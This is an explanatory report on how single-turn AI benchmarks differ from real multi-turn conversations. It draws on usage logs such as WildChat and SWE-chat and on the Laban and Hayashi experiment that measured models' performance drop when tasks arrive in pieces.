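# How single-turn benchmarks differ from real use of AI assistants, and how to build realistic tests

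## How does a benchmark question differ from a real session?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) through the tasks and use the score to stand in for an ability that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one. A good score is meaningful only to the extent that the task resembles what people care about.

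People want AI assistants to help with their own work, and their requests often look different from exam questions. A user may begin with an incomplete request, read the response, and only then see what was missing. Yet Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) write in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* that most evaluations still put the whole task into a single user message.

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A session is one continuous conversation of one or more turns. In a single-turn benchmark, each item is one complete message, and only the reply counts towards the score.

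### What the model receives

A language model usually keeps nothing between replies. An assistant can refer to earlier messages because, by default, the software that calls the model sends the full conversation again with every new message, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. (A newer feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, so the developer sends only the new part.) The messages become one long text, with markers to show where the user stops and the assistant starts, and the model continues that text by writing the next reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", which are the short chunks of text that models read and write.

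When the model writes a reply, it reads its own earlier replies, including their mistakes. Since the history is only text, a tester can make it up. Anthropic notes that the earlier assistant messages do not have to come from Claude. Tests with a fixed history rely on this. The tester supplies the earlier turns, and the tested model answers the last user message as though it had taken part in the whole conversation.

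### One email, as an item and as a session

Suppose a freelance designer has to tell a client that a brochure will be late. As a benchmark item, the task might read:

> Write an email of at most 120 words to Marta Lindqvist, a client of four years. Tell her that the brochure due on Friday 12 June will arrive on Wednesday 17 June because the illustrator has been ill. Apologise once, offer no discount, and propose a phone call on Monday.

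The benchmark question contains everything the model needs, and a grader can check each requirement, such as the word count, the dates and the single apology. In a real session, the same designer is at her desk with an assistant open.

She starts by typing that she needs help with an email to a client because something is going to be late. This request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the assistant needs to do the task as she wants. The assistant has to choose between asking her for the facts and writing a draft with gaps in it, a choice that doesn't arise in the benchmark item. Either course is defensible, and each leads to a different second message from her. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use online tools, includes a similar everyday example. A user who asks "What games are happening this weekend?" may leave out the sport or the place, and how the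 assistant handles the omission changes what the user says next.

Suppose the assistant writes a draft with blanks, and the designer fills in some of them in the second turn. She says that the job is a brochure, that it was due on Friday but will now be Wednesday, and that "we've had illness". The assistant has to merge these facts into the existing draft and interpret the last one, which is ambiguous. (A request is ambiguous if it has several readings and underspecified if it lacks information, and many requests are both.) The assistant guesses that the designer herself was ill and writes a 190-word version.

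Suppose a user writes "Make it shorter" in the third turn of a session. "It" refers to a draft that exists only in the assistant's previous reply, so the request makes no sense outside the session. This dependence of a message on earlier ones is called context carryover. The user also gives no word limit, so the assistant has to judge which sentences she can spare. Revising a text through repeated small requests like this is called iterative refinement.

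In the fourth turn she notices the error and says that the illustrator was ill, not her. The assistant must correct this wherever it occurs, leave the rest alone and keep the email from growing back to its old length. The model's input still contains two copies of the false version along with the correction.

Then she decides Marta would take this better on the phone, and asks what to say if Marta wants money off. The assistant now has to drop the email format but keep the facts about Wednesday and the illustrator. She hasn't said whether "shorter" still applies to notes for a phone call. The discount is the most telling detail, because the benchmark item included it as a settled instruction, while in the session she didn't think about it until she had a draft in front of her, and she wants advice on it.

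In a real session, the assistant also has to work out what the task now is at each point, but these differences don't make the writing itself harder.

### More turns do not make a test real

Tests differ in how many turns they have and in where their text comes from. The text is synthetic if the test's authors or a model wrote it for the test, and observed if it comes from recorded use. Both single-turn and multi-turn tests exist with each kind of text, so a multi-turn test isn't necessarily realistic, and a test built from real prompts doesn't necessarily contain real conversations.

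GSM8K is single-turn and synthetic. Human writers composed its 8,500 problems from scratch (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*).

Arena-Hard-Auto is also single-turn, but its questions come from real people. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) drew 500 prompts from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They removed every multi-turn conversation. A model then scored each remaining prompt on seven qualities, including whether it asks for a specific, well-defined output. The researchers dropped prompts that scored below six, which would probably have excluded the designer's opening message.

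By contrast, *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes EvolIF, a benchmark that tests models in long conversations without a human user. At each turn, a program decides whether a simulated user stays on the topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and which requirements to add, change or remove. Language models then write the user's message in one of 500 personal styles. The conversation ends when the tested model fails three times in a row. Conversations with GPT-5 lasted 19 turns on average.

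*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks selected from WildChat, a collection of about a million recorded conversations between people and chatbots. A task may include up to four earlier turns from the conversation, but these are fixed, and the tested model writes only the final reply.

| | Synthetic | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues | Arena-Hard-Auto, from Li and colleagues |
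| Multi-turn | EvolIF, from Jia and colleagues | WildBench, from Lin and colleagues |

The observed material in the right-hand column has usually been filtered. Lin and colleagues discarded conversations of more than five turns, reasoning that these tend to wander between topics. They also discarded user queries of fewer than ten tokens, which excludes requests like "make it shorter", and tasks that all of their grading models rated easy. Even if real users wrote every word of such a test, the selection can still favour the long, self-contained requests that look most like benchmark items.

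### Why testing settled on single questions

Benchmarks use single questions partly for historical reasons. Laban and Hayashi (2025) point out in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that language models of the GPT-2 and T5 generation could not handle a conversation, so there was nothing multi-turn to test. Single questions also have practical advantages, which two OpenAI test sets from 2021 illustrate well.

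GSM8K is a benchmark of math word problems. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets. The solution takes a few steps of arithmetic and ends in one number, 6. A program can easily compare the model's answer with that number, and the result will be the same every time.

The other is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. A computer runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its behaviour, with an average of 7.7 per problem. Comparing the code with a reference solution would not work because many different programs can do the same job. The problems were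 written for the benchmark because the models had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to published problems. Only new problems could show whether a model was doing more than recalling solutions.

Real programming involves repeated attempts and bug fixes. Chen and colleagues approximated this by drawing 100 answers from the model for each problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed, which raised their best model's score from 37.7% to 77.5%. This is a reasonable stand-in for trial and error, but it leaves out the person who looks at the working program and asks for something else.

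A test is harder to repeat once it has a second turn. Two models that receive the same first message give different replies, a real user answers those replies differently, and by the third turn the models are no longer taking the same test. Human judgement also costs more. Li and colleagues put the cost of running one model through their 500 prompts, with another model as the judge, at $20, and report that the live Chatbot Arena uses more than 10,000 prompts per model. These difficulties may help explain why Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10%.

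The best models now score close to the maximum on the early benchmarks. Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a programming model whose 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, puts frontier models at 95% or above and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the dataset. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, the nine models that Tack and colleagues ran in 2026 scored between 95.5% and 99.0%. This is usually called saturation, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues define in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) as the point where the best models score near the maximum and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. They found it in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. They add that saturation is not a problem if the test was valid, because the task is then solved. That seems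 right for GSM8K, as long as the task is taken to be school arithmetic with all the numbers given at the start.

### The first multi-turn tests, and why most are episodic

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noticed that users strongly preferred models tuned for conversation to the raw models they were built from, yet standard benchmarks barely distinguished the two. As an example, they took a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds and added a follow-up asking how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B, the raw model, repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, explained the effects on mortgage rates, grocery prices and jobs.

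MT-Bench has 80 hand-written questions of two turns each, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Since no stored answer could cover such replies, GPT-4 judged them. It agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

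The tested model's first reply is in the history when the follow-up arrives, so some real context carries over. But the follow-up is fully specified and stays the same whatever the model wrote. For example, one mathematics item gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then asks for an x at which f(x) = 0. Because f(2) = 0, a correct first answer gives away the second, but a grader can still mark either answer without looking at the other.

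*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) contains 168 dialogues that average almost seven turns. The researchers read real conversations and sorted what users do into four patterns. In recollection, the assistant must remember something from earlier, such as an instruction to start every reply with a word beginning with "c"; in expansion, the user asks different questions about one topic; in refinement, the user adds or changes instructions; and in follow-up, the user builds on the assistant's last reply. The dialogues themselves are synthetic. The researchers adapted existing datasets or had GPT-4 write new material, which they checked by hand.

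They also built single-turn versions of every pattern except follow-up, by putting a turn and the context it needed into one message. Most models did worse in the conversation than on the single-turn versions. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 dropped from 9.17 on the single-turn versions to 8.84 in conversation, and Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller model, dropped from 7.55 to 5.47. These models are long out of date, but the method of comparison is less so.

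The twins were possible because the turns in these conversations, though related, are subtasks that a grader can evaluate separately. Laban and Hayashi call such conversations episodic. They found that most multi-turn tests up to 2025 were of this kind, which is appealing because it keeps nearly all the conveniences of a single question. They object that episodic tests overestimate how well models handle conversation, because the model never has to piece together one task from several incomplete messages. When they made models do that, scores fell well below the single-turn level.

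Defenders of episodic tests say that separate categories show which skill is failing. Laban and Hayashi reply that this makes the multi-turn tasks different from the single-turn ones, which prevents a direct comparison. Their criticism is fair to MT-Bench but less fair to MT-Eval, which includes single-turn versions of its tasks to allow that comparison. In both benchmarks, though, the conversation already contains the information a good answer needs by the time the model has to answer. The designer's first message lacks that information, and a grader who saw only that message and the resulting draft could hardly tell whether the draft was useful to the designer.

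## What do logs of real use show, and whose use do they record?

A log is a record of real conversations with an assistant. Logs can show how often people open with a request as incomplete as the designer's, and what they do after the first reply. Most logs belong to the companies that run the assistants. Researchers elsewhere rely on a few public collections, each covering particular people using a particular service.

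### Most sessions are short, but most messages are not the first

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) records conversations with a free chatbot on the Hugging Face website. The researchers paid for the chatbot's use of OpenAI's models, and anybody could use it without an account after agreeing on two successive screens that their data might be published. The first release covers 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. The average conversation has 2.5 turns. About 59% have only one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten.

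LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and a demonstration site for the Vicuna model. Its average is 2.0 turns. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) puts the share of conversations with just one user message and one reply at 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and over 60% in WildChat. (It calls these "2-turn" conversations, evidently because it counts each message as a turn. Published figures can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.)

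These figures seem to favour single-turn benchmarks because they count sessions rather than messages. WildChat's first release has about 2.64 million turns, and only 1.04 million of them open a conversation. The other 61% come later in a conversation, and more than three quarters of all messages belong to multi-turn sessions. A tester who samples sessions at random will therefore get mostly single questions, while one who samples messages will get mostly messages that follow earlier ones. Not all of these continue the earlier request, since Zhao and colleagues found that users often change topic. For example, one user asked whether a Chinese phrase was a compliment and then asked for the equation of a circle.

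Other logs contain longer sessions. *ShareChat* (2025) describes 142,808 conversations from five chat platforms, with a mean of 4.6 turns and a median of 2. The platforms differ a good deal. In the part of ShareChat that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyses, conversations with Gemini have a mean of 11.2 exchanges and a median of 3, and those with ChatGPT a mean of 7.5 and the same median. Perplexity, an AI search engine, has a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1. A mean so far above the median comes from a small number of very long conversations. (WildChat also comes out longer in this analysis, at a mean of 3.3 and a median of 2, so the numbers don't carry over to the full collections.)

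*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports on 4,000 real customer-service conversations with a company's AI agents. Only 24.3% had a single user turn, the median was three, and the longest 5% had about ten or more. The customers' text had a median length of 19 words. This is the only customer-service log in this report with published figures.

Sessions with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, are longer still. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered sessions from developers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that records what the user and the agent did and links it to the code the user kept. The developers publish these records on GitHub. The September 2026 version of the dataset has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects and more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 prompts per session.

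| Log | Mean turns | Median turns | Single-turn sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, from Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 | 1 | about 59% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.0 | 1 | about 67% |
| *ShareChat* | 4.6 | 2 | – |
| Customer service, from *Screen Before You Serve* | – | 3 | 24% |
| SWE-chat, from Baumann and colleagues | about 13 | – | – |

### Correcting, rewording and starting again

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how users respond to the replies they get. Grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure they understand each other. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each message in samples from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat by its role in grounding. Two of the labels are repair, which corrects a misunderstanding directly, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python," and reformulation, which puts the same request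 in other words.

Repairs and reformulations together make up about 23% of user messages, compared with about 7% in MultiWOZ, an older collection in which a person plays the assistant. Misunderstandings also tend to persist. In WildChat, the chance that a message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12%, but it rose to 30% if the previous message had too. Users asked follow-ups, which build on a reply that worked (for instance, by requesting a longer story), 15.6 times as often as the assistants did.

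Some users give up on a session and start another. Among repeat WildChat users, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repeating or correcting an instruction they had given in the previous half hour. Some of the single-turn sessions in the table are therefore probably parts of longer attempts.

The rate of correction is higher in coding. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Much of the pushback is probably ordinary steering, since their definition includes supplying information that the agent lacked, as well as rejecting its work and reporting failures. The model that labelled the sessions scored 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects how the agent pursues it. Users who changed the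 goal itself were much rarer, appearing in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code and 8.0% of the rest.

### How often something is missing, and who asks about it

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often requests leave out important facts. A language model sorted 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, into three groups. Queries were sufficient if they gave all the important facts, slightly underspecified if a good answer was possible without the missing ones, and critically underspecified if a good answer would be difficult. More than 23% were critically underspecified, including one that asked for places to park near 72nd St without naming the city.

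This figure is rough because Herlihy and colleagues had not yet checked the model's labels against human judgement. They also point out that reasonable people who don't know what the user wanted may disagree about what is missing. OpenAssistant's prompts were also crowdsourced, so many of the writers may have had no real task to finish. Herlihy and colleagues expect a higher rate among novices, because many OpenAssistant contributors were used to writing prompts. For WildChat, we have only Zhao and colleagues' impression, from reading examples, that natural prompts are often not explicit and need more than one exchange.

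Assistants seldom ask for the missing facts. GPT-4 usually answered directly, even when the query left out critical details. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that this comes from training, because the people who rate replies usually see one at a time, so an attempted answer looks more helpful to them than a question, whose value only appears in the next turn. In the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had asked for in 45%. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns.

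Shaikh and colleagues' conclusion that models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification comes from comparing assistants with users, who clarified in 6% of their messages. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so a low rate is not a fault in itself. However, the models' users then had to correct or reword much more often than MultiWOZ's users did. That counts against the models, though the comparison is rough because MultiWOZ's tasks are different.

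### Habits formed on older models

People also learn how to talk to an assistant, and seem to do so early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users through almost 140,000 sessions. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you", and measured how much each new message differed from the same person's earlier ones.

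The regular users kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate, about two for every three sessions, but the average user settled on two to four ways of wording requests within about five sessions. These ways differed from person to person. One user began with "Please" and full sentences, then dropped both and wrote one instruction after another, often adding "simple words only" and a word limit.

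People who used a given word or phrase in their first five sessions went on to use it between 6 and 49 times as often as people who hadn't. This doesn't prove that the first sessions created the habit, since somebody who says "please" to everyone will say it to a chatbot in both early and later sessions. The association held in a regression that allowed for differences between users, but Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim.

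When 246 users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started to experiment again. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last messages to GPT-3.5 about as much as a beginner's messages differ from one another.

A recorded message therefore reflects both what the user wanted and what they had come to expect from the model of the time. About three quarters of the conversations in WildChat's first release were with GPT-3.5. A user who found in 2023 that the model lost track of long instructions might have started sending one small piece at a time. From the log, she would seem to prefer small pieces, although she might give a current model the whole job at once. If she had stopped asking for things the old model did badly, those needs would not appear in the log. Zhu and colleagues looked only at opening messages, so it remains unclear whether habits of refining and correcting form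 in the same way.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found similar stability in private data, following 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Over that time, an individual's messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length. The change across all users was about three times as large because people who joined later wrote differently from the start. New users can therefore make an existing log out of date even if the people in it don't change how they write.

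### What people ask for and what benchmarks test

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared what people use assistants for with what benchmarks test. They used a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers to identify six things people want help with: summarising, technical problems, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. They checked this list against data from Anthropic that links over four million Claude prompts to a catalogue of job tasks. In this data, the 100 most frequent tasks, out of 35,014, account for just over half of all use.

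Next they reviewed the benchmarks that AI companies commonly report for new models, including exam-style tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition. They found suitable benchmarks for only four of the six capabilities. They sorted the capabilities by their own judgement and the categories overlap, so the exact count matters less than the finding that some capabilities lack a suitable benchmark. A catalogue of job tasks also covers little of people's private lives, such as the friend who has stopped talking to one of Herlihy's users. And nearly half of use is spread over almost 35,000 rarer tasks, so a test of the top 100 would miss much of that use.

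Coding shows a similar mismatch. Coding benchmarks mostly grade the code that an agent writes, but the most common specific request in SWE-chat was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts, against 12.1% for writing new code). *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with the problem statements in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, and finds that most of the real requests are casual commands. The comparison leaves out later prompts, which make up more than 90% of the prompts in SWE-chat.

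### Whose conversations these are

Zhao and colleagues warn that most WildChat users probably have some connection with IT, because Hugging Face, which hosted the chatbot, is a site for developers. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison of WildChat with Bing Copilot supports this. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot's conversations during the study, and were far rarer in WildChat.

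Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use. Their conclusion is convincing, but Bing Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it is attached to a search engine and probably attracts more look-ups than other assistants.

The later release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, has huge spikes of traffic in which identical templates arrive repeatedly, for example to translate text, so part of the log isn't conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore discarded everything from September 2024 onwards. Niche uses can also make up a noticeable part of a log. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing such collections, points to a cluster of WildChat requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Anonymity probably shapes the content too. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5%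 of user messages in WildChat as toxic, most of them sexual.

WildChat is unusually varied in language, with 53% of turns in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian, whereas LMSYS-Chat-1M is 78% English. But researchers often use only the English data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, fewer than half of the total, and then removes immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial conversations. Shaikh and colleagues and Herlihy and colleagues also used only English. The rates of correction, underspecification and clarification given above for chatbots are therefore weak evidence about people who write in other languages.

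SWE-chat covers early adopters of a new tool who work on public projects. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own project to develop that tool, and none come from companies' private code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) adds 14,789 sessions from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files, but these also come from public projects on GitHub.

Public logs also leave out failed sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced. The average success rating in SWE-chat is 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would drop to 65.9 if abandoned sessions, scored as zero, made up 10% of the total, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

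Even a log this recent can become outdated. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months.

### Consent and what cleaning leaves behind

WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published before they could type anything, and the developers recorded in SWE-chat chose a tool that publishes their sessions. This consent covers only the user. If the designer had used WildChat to write her email, she would have agreed to publish what it said about Marta Lindqvist and the sick illustrator without their knowledge.

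Zhao and colleagues used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar details from WildChat. They list ten languages in which these tools worked, but WildChat contains 68, and they don't report how much personal information remained. Such tools look for recognisable items, so they might delete Marta's name but leave the brochure, the dates and the illness, which could be enough for somebody who knows her to identify her. Baumann and colleagues used similar tools on SWE-chat and also searched for passwords and access keys, which developers sometimes paste into prompts.

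WildChat also gives the user's country and state, and replaces each internet address with a code that stays the same across conversations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use the code to link one person's conversations, and both studies of users' habits did so. Linking them could also help someone identify a user by combining details that are harmless separately.

### What the companies can see

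Companies that run AI assistants can follow a person much more reliably than researchers who use public logs. Microsoft identifies Copilot users by their accounts and cookies, while WildChat users may change IP address or share one. Hicke and Tomlinson worked with the Copilot data at Microsoft but could not release it, and they report only averages over more than 200 users.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish summaries of their usage data. Hicke and Tomlinson describe *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) as giving trends across all users, and Anthropic's Economic Index of March 2026 as comparing people by how long ago they signed up. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which also draws on ChatGPT, covers workplace use, which public logs largely miss. Miller and Tang obtained data from Anthropic that lists each job task with its percentage of prompts. Testers can use such percentages to choose which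 tasks to include, but the percentages don't supply real messages to give a model.

Some companies build tests from their private logs. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a large collection of real user logs and had models write similar conversations, so that no user's data would leak. Because the logs are private, outsiders can't check how closely the new conversations resemble them.

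Public and private data can also disagree. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that Claude Code stopped to ask a question much less often in SWE-chat than in Anthropic's study of its own traffic. Differences in users, software versions or counting methods could each explain the gap, and researchers without access to Anthropic's logs can't easily find out which does.

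## How much worse do models do when a task arrives in pieces?

Logs show that people often leave out information and supply it later. We can't measure from the logs how much worse models do as a result, because nobody gave the same model the same task in one complete message for comparison. Laban and Hayashi ran that comparison. They took questions from existing single-turn benchmarks, cut each one into pieces, and had a simulated user give the model one piece at a time.

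They posted the paper in May 2025 and published the final version at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the project's web page, records that it won a Best Paper Award there. The figures below come from the ICLR version. (The opening figure of Laban and Hayashi's preprint gives the average fall as 35%, although its abstract already had the 39% that the ICLR version uses throughout.)

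### Cutting a question into shards

Laban and Hayashi call the method sharding and the pieces shards. One of their examples is a problem from GSM8K. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. (Eight melt in an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.)

First, a language model splits the problem into segments that each hold one piece of information. The researchers drop any problem that yields fewer than three segments. The model then rewrites each segment as a "shard", something a person might type on its own, and puts the main request first. The first shard here is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other four mention the fight with his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. The shards after the first must make sense in any order.

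Next, the researchers check that splitting the question lost no information. A model answers the original question, the full list of shards, and the same list in shuffled order, ten times each. If the model's score on either list is below 80% of its score on the original, the researchers discard the question. Finally, two of them read every remaining set of shards and can edit or reject it. Preparing 100 questions takes about three hours of human work.

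Together, the shards contain the same facts as the original. But the first shard has no numbers, so a model that tries to answer straight away has to make some up.

### A conversation with a simulated user

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best, and rewords it casually. Its instructions describe a lazy person in a hurry who reveals at most one shard per message, never repeats one and never asks questions. If the assistant asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user gives the shard with that information. If the assistant asks about something that no shard covers, the simulated user says something like "I don't know".

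Only an answer can be right or wrong, so a classifier, also GPT-4o-mini, sorts each of the assistant's replies into one of seven types: an answer attempt, one clarifying question, several questions, a discussion, a hedge between several possible answers, a refusal or an empty reply. If the reply is an answer attempt, an extractor copies out the number or block of code so that the surrounding explanation doesn't interfere with the grading. The original benchmark's check then grades the extracted answer.

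The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out, and the best attempt counts. A model that receives five shards can have five tries, but only one in the single-turn version. Nobody tells the model that the task will arrive in pieces. Laban and Hayashi checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that simulation errors disadvantaged the assistant in fewer than 2% of them, far too few to explain the results.

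### How the concatenated condition rules out rewording

The experiment compares a full condition, where the model gets the original question, with a sharded condition, where it gets the question in pieces, turn by turn. A model may do worse in the sharded condition because the information arrives over several turns, or because rewording the question into pieces lost or blurred a fact.

The concatenated condition separates these explanations by giving the model all the shards at once, as a list in a single message. The wording is the same as in the sharded version, but the model has all the information from the start. If a model does well on the full and concatenated versions and badly on the sharded one, the rewording can't be the cause.

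On average, models scored 95.1% as well on the concatenated version as on the full one, though three of the smallest models scored only 86–92% as well. The 80% filter raised these figures by removing the questions whose scores fell most after rewording, so the 95.1% shouldn't be taken as a general finding about rewording. The control remains valid because it only has to show that rewording doesn't much lower scores on the questions in the test. However, it doesn't cover the second rewording, which the simulated user does. In the hand check, the simulated user passed on exactly one complete shard about 96% of the time.

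Two further conditions test repetition as a remedy. In the recap condition, the sharded conversation ends with an extra message that tells the model its earlier answers were wrong and lists all the shards. In the snowball condition, every message repeats all the earlier shards and adds a new one.

### A fall of 25 points, or of 39%

Laban and Hayashi split about 600 instructions from six tasks into pieces. The tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling online tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. They tested 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each of the three main conditions. The experiment took more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. All 15 models are now out of date, so their scores may not apply to current models.

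Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. The paper's two figures for the drop don't seem to agree. The introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score, while the abstract gives an average fall of 39%.

The 39% is an average of relative falls. For each model and task, the researchers worked out what share of the full score the model kept in the sharded condition, and then they averaged the shares. GPT-4o's scores show how this works:

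| Task | Full | Sharded | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 88.4 | 61.3 | 69% |
| Database queries | 93.6 | 42.3 | 45% |
| Tool calls | 96.1 | 65.0 | 68% |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 20.5 | 49% |
| Mathematics | 93.8 | 67.9 | 72% |
| Summaries | 23.9 | 10.6 | 44% |

The shares average 58% for GPT-4o, which counts as a fall of 42%. Across all the models, they average 61%, which gives the 39% fall. This method weights tasks with low scores as heavily as tasks with high scores. GPT-4o lost 26 points in mathematics and only 13 on summaries, but the loss on summaries counts twice as much.

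The 39% figure is better documented than the 90% and 65%, which appear only in the introduction, with no explanation of which models and tasks they cover. Simple averages over the whole results table are about 66 and 40, a similar drop in points from a much lower start. The introduction's figures look more like those of a strong model on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, where GPT-4.1 averaged 94 on the full version and 63 on the sharded one.

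Stronger models started with higher scores but lost about the same proportion as weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its full performance and Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did no better than the rest. The type of task made more difference, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropping from 78 to 66 in Python but from 95 to 33 in tool calls.

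In a seventh task, Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither model's score fell. The models could translate each new pair of sentences and add it to the end. In the other tasks, a new piece can change the whole answer, as the detail about melting snowballs does. The result supports their complaint that episodic tests, in which each turn can be handled separately, make models look better at conversation than they are.

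### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can't show whether a model got slightly worse every time or much worse some of the time. The researchers therefore calculated three numbers from the ten scores S₁ to S₁₀ for each instruction:

- mean performance, P = (S₁ + … + S₁₀) / 10
- aptitude, A = the 90th percentile of the scores, which stands for a good run
- unreliability, U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile, which is the distance between a good run and a bad one

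Suppose a model summarises some documents ten times with everything in one message and scores 85, 85, 88, 90, 90, 90, 90, 92, 95 and 95. Its mean is 90, its aptitude is 95 and its unreliability is 95 − 85 = 10. When the same task arrives in pieces, it scores 20, 20, 45, 55, 60, 65, 70, 85, 90 and 90. Its aptitude only drops to 90, but its mean falls to 60 and its unreliability rises to 90 − 20 = 70. The mean falls mostly because the model's weaker runs score much lower than before.

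When tasks arrived in pieces instead of all at once, models' aptitude (their 90th percentile score) fell by 16% on average, and their unreliability (the gap between their 90th and 10th percentile scores) rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th percentile score dropped from 83 to 71, and its 10th percentile score from 70 to 20. Better models were also more reliable when they got the whole task at once, but nearly all models had a gap of around 50 points between good and bad runs when it arrived in pieces.

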